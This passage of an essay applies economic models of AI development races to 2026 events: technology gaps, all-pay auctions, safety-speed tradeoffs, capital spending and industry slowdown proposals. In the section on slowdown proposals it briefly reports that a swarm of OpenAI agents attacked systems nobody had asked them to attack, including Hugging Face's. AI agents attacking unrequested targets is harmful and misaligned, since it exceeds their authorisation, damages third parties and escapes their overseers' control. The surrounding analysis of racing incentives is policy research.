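How large the lead becomes depends on how strongly copying responds to the technology gap. In the "stable gap" case with ample hardware, if λ_x starts at −0.15 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of technology gap, the lead stops growing only when the leader's income is more than a million times the follower's. If λ_x falls by 1 for each unit, the lead stops growing when the leader's income is about four times the follower's. Fixed coefficients are therefore reasonable for deciding whether a small lead starts to grow, but much less so for predicting whether it reaches a hundredfold.

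The model also omits trade, except indirectly through the coefficients for copying. A follower that cannot build a leading model may be able to buy access to one. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) represents this with an equation in which a country closes a fixed share of its distance from the world frontier each year, and the share rises with its openness to trade. If the frontier improves 25% a year and the country closes half the distance each year, its AI ends up two thirds as effective as the frontier and its lag stays constant, even though it develops nothing itself.

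Sytsma replies that imports could also reduce a follower's incentive to develop its own AI. Openness does not always help the poorer country either. Alonso, Berg and colleagues modelled a rich and a poor country in which robots replace workers in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020). The rich country gained more because its higher wages had already led it to use more robots. When capital could cross borders, it flowed towards the rich country, and the poor country's output fell for a time. In a version where robots replaced only unskilled workers, falling prices for the poor country's exports could permanently lower its output.

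The model leaves out trade. This is more reasonable for the United States and China, which restrict each other's access to technology, than for the United States and Germany. The model also leaves out third countries and alliances, and it assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under human control.

### Measuring the coefficients

The hardware gap is one of the easier quantities to measure. The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI compute as China, which makes *h* about 2. In the simulations, the strongest two-year head start opens a gap of the same size before any feedback. By the model's test, the United States has ample hardware unless its lead in deployment is just as large.

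Researchers also measure the technology gap, but their results do not yet yield a usable estimate of λ_x. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October, possibly on a different measure.

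If the gap really halved between June and October, and copying was the only cause, λ_x would be about −2, seven times the lowest value in the simulations. But a single new model can change these figures a lot, and the technology equation also includes the head start and learning from deployment. To separate these two effects from copying, researchers would need data from many years, or from many pairs of countries whose gaps moved differently.

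Figures on deployment are less complete. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares each country's use of Claude with the use expected from its population. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected and Nigeria 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference. Use of Claude alone is a poor guide to the gap between the United States and China. Comparable annual figures for all AI systems would show how quickly gaps between countries close, which would give an estimate of λ_z.

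The effect of income on hardware, μ, is partly observable. Sytsma bases the lower limit for μ on cloud infrastructure spending, which was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4% of world output. That figure measures how much the world spends, but not how much more a country would spend if its income rose relative to its rival's.

Sytsma found no precedent for β or ρ. Data from companies could give a first estimate of β. If deployment improves technology a great deal, developers with more users should improve faster than others with the same research compute. OpenAI had far more revenue than Anthropic in 2025 but fell behind it in 2026. This is only weak evidence against a very large β, because revenue is only a rough measure of use.

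Measuring deployment also matters because one country could lead in technology and the other in deployment. Sytsma's simulations always give the leader a head start in every area, so they leave out this case. Another simulation, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), suggests that China could narrow the gap in output, and perhaps overtake the United States, once AI systems work independently and output depends most on how many there are.

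In Sytsma's equations, a country with worse technology can overtake the leader by using more AI. In one case with the "stable gap" coefficients and ample hardware, one country has technology 65% better, while the other uses 2.2 times as much AI. The second country learns faster because it uses more AI, takes the technology lead after about five years, and then pulls further ahead.

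## How belief in a single winner shapes the race

AI developers must decide how much to spend before anybody knows whether a lead will grow or fade. They act on the prize they expect, so the belief that one company will take everything can start a race even if it is false. In this section, "the leader" means a company, except when discussing rival states.

### The all-pay auction

Economists often model a race with a single winner as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Likewise, a firm that finishes second in a research race does not get its research budget back.

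Suppose two equally capable firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion. Neither can settle on a fixed budget, because a rival that knew the budget would spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its strategy, each spends an unpredictable amount, equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100 billion. A firm that spends $40 billion against such a rival wins 40% of the time, so it breaks even on average, as it would with any other budget up to $100 billion. On average, each firm spends $50 billion, and together they spend the full value of the prize.

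If lower places pay too, the average total spending of *n* equal firms is

(sum of all prizes) − *n* × (prize for last place).

This is because a firm can always spend nothing and collect the last prize, and competition drives everybody's expected profit down to that amount.

| Firms | Prizes ($ billion) | Average total spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100, 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 70, 30 | 40 |
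| 2 | 50, 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 100, 0, 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 50, 50, 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 50, 30, 20 | 40 |

When two firms compete, a prize for second place greatly reduces each firm's incentive to outspend the other. But three firms competing for two good places spend as much as they would if only first place had a prize. Firms can therefore spend heavily because they fear being left out of a small group of winners, even if none expects to win alone.

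Firms that wrongly believe there will be a single winner can waste money on the race. If two firms expect the winner to take $100 billion, they spend $100 billion between them. If customers then divide their business equally, each firm gets the $50 billion it could have had without racing, so the $100 billion they paid their suppliers was wasted.

Spending falls when the firms are unequal. If one firm gets twice as much from each dollar, its rival often gives up, and average total spending halves to $50 billion.

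### Racing and safety

A developer can also try to win by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

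Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

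*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that is above 1. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1, so that dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

| Enmity | Teams | Risk of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
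| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but the risk can fall when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a weak team that takes big risks is less likely to win.

Enmity can also represent how unequally firms share profits. If two firms split profits 70 to 30, the loser gets 43% of what the winner gets, so *e* is 0.57. If no firm knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the risk then falls from 50% to 12.5%. It reaches zero once the loser gets at least half as much as the winner. With five firms, it reaches zero only if each loser gets at least 80% as much as the winner.

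The model probably exaggerates the danger from purely commercial rivalry. For a company, bankruptcy may be as bad as a disaster, but its owners and staff would much rather lose to a rival than face a disaster. The information result also complicates the case for having developers publish more about their progress. Publishing could help them verify an agreement to slow down, but in this model, which has no agreements, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's progress.

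### When reaching AGI is worse than nobody reaching it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone. In the model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

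In the model, reaching AGI has positive expected value for the firm that does so if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

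Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 1,000. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 5% with two firms and rises by three percentage points with each additional firm.

| Firms | Risk | Expected value if the firm reaches AGI first | If a rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 45 | −50 |
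| 3 | 8% | 12 | −80 |
| 4 | 11% | −21 | −110 |
| 5 | 14% | −54 | −140 |

Here the critical number of firms lies between three and four. With five firms, everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each firm would still be better off by 86 if it won than if it lost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the AGI race, that the loss from a catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out when a competitor compares acting first with waiting.

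The NBER model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first. If a rival's safe AGI were worth 50 to each loser, the advantage of winning in the last row would fall from 86 to 43, and firms would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. If two firms instead split a fixed prize of 100 equally, they would have no reason to hurry, but AGI would also become less attractive, worth −2.5 to each of them at a 5% risk.

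In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend part of the resources on safety, but it increases the risk when there are more. Restricting compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry with very few developers.

Other assumptions reverse the result about the number of firms. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose combined activity destroys all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. The case for reducing the number of developers therefore depends on which model better describes AI. The case for sharing the prize depends less on the choice of model, because a smaller gap between winning and losing gives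 firms less to gain from taking risks.

### Spending in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

The spending is less like an all-pay auction, in which losing bidders also pay, than it looks. More than half of the expected total comes from Amazon ($220 billion) and Microsoft ($170 billion), whose cloud businesses can profit whichever developer wins. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, does not expect a single winner in models. A company that falls behind can also recover some of the cost of a data centre by renting it out, as SpaceX does.

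The amounts are also small compared with the prize some developers describe. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. That is about 40 times what the four companies will spend this year. If the companies were sure one firm would collect that much every year, the auction model would predict far higher spending. But they may be unable to spend more because money, chips and construction are limited. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late.

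Spending is poor evidence of what companies believe, because much of it could be justified either by an ordinary expectation that cloud computing will grow or by a small chance of an enormous prize. A 1% chance of winning $100 trillion has an expected value of $1 trillion.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, senior staff at several leading AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. The letter followed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

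Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was by then ahead of OpenAI in revenue, went further in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers give independent evaluators access similar to employees', that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

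Competition law makes the second step difficult, because rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly may be acting as a cartel. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they rely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, and present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

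Critics suspected a commercial motive. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The all-pay auction shows why the motive is hard to tell. If both firms in the first example agreed to halve their budgets, each would keep the same chance of winning and together they would save $50 billion. Both firms that care only about profit and firms that fear a catastrophe would want that agreement. Bueno de Mesquita makes the same point about calls for regulation, which firms may support because common rules reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals.

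A company can therefore support a joint slowdown and still expect a single winner. The terms it proposes are better evidence of what it expects. If American developers halved their pace while Chinese developers, who are on average seven months behind, continued at full speed, the Chinese developers would catch up in 14 months. A company convinced that the first to reach AGI takes everything should therefore refuse to slow down until China agreed to do the same. Amodei says his steps need not happen in strict order, but he also wants to maintain export controls, which would slow China's progress. He writes that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so he evidently still values being ahead.

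Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is harder to reconcile with a belief in one winner. He describes a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and argues that a leading company can influence the others to adopt safer practices, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. In its 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic instead predicted a lead that nobody could overcome, but Amodei has reasons to sound less threatening while regulators are watching.

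### Delays and pauses

A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its statements. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Its restricted preview of Mythos, for example, cost it sales, but its own staff could still use the model for research, so the delay did not necessarily slow Anthropic in a race to AGI. Delays can also be involuntary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 because government officials were worried about its capabilities.

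A company that expects a single winner has more to lose by pausing training. Altman said the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI evidently did not think that any delay would lose it the race, or thought that continuing was even more dangerous.

Developers want others to join them in longer slowdowns. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which each developer would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which is information developers rarely share. But that same autumn, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment because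 it could help competitors. Developers seem willing to cooperate on safety while still guarding their advantages.

### Racing without expecting to take everything

Companies have commercial reasons to race even if several rivals survive. In a market worth $200 billion a year, ten percentage points of market share bring in $20 billion, which is enough to justify a lot of spending. Karpf describes the current contest as a race for market share and investors' money. If training costs leave room for only three developers, the fourth has to race to stay in business.

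A developer may also race because it trusts itself more than its rivals. Suppose it thinks its own AGI would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a rival's would carry 20%. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, the 15-point difference in risk makes being first worth 150 to it, even if AGI earns no profit. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

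But every developer can believe this about the others. Each then cuts precautions to stay ahead, until its own system is no safer than the one it feared. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race, and that its supporters may overestimate the gains. Sharing profits would not remove the motive to race, because each developer is trying to prevent a catastrophe. Each would need evidence that its rivals were being careful, which independent evaluators inside each company could provide.
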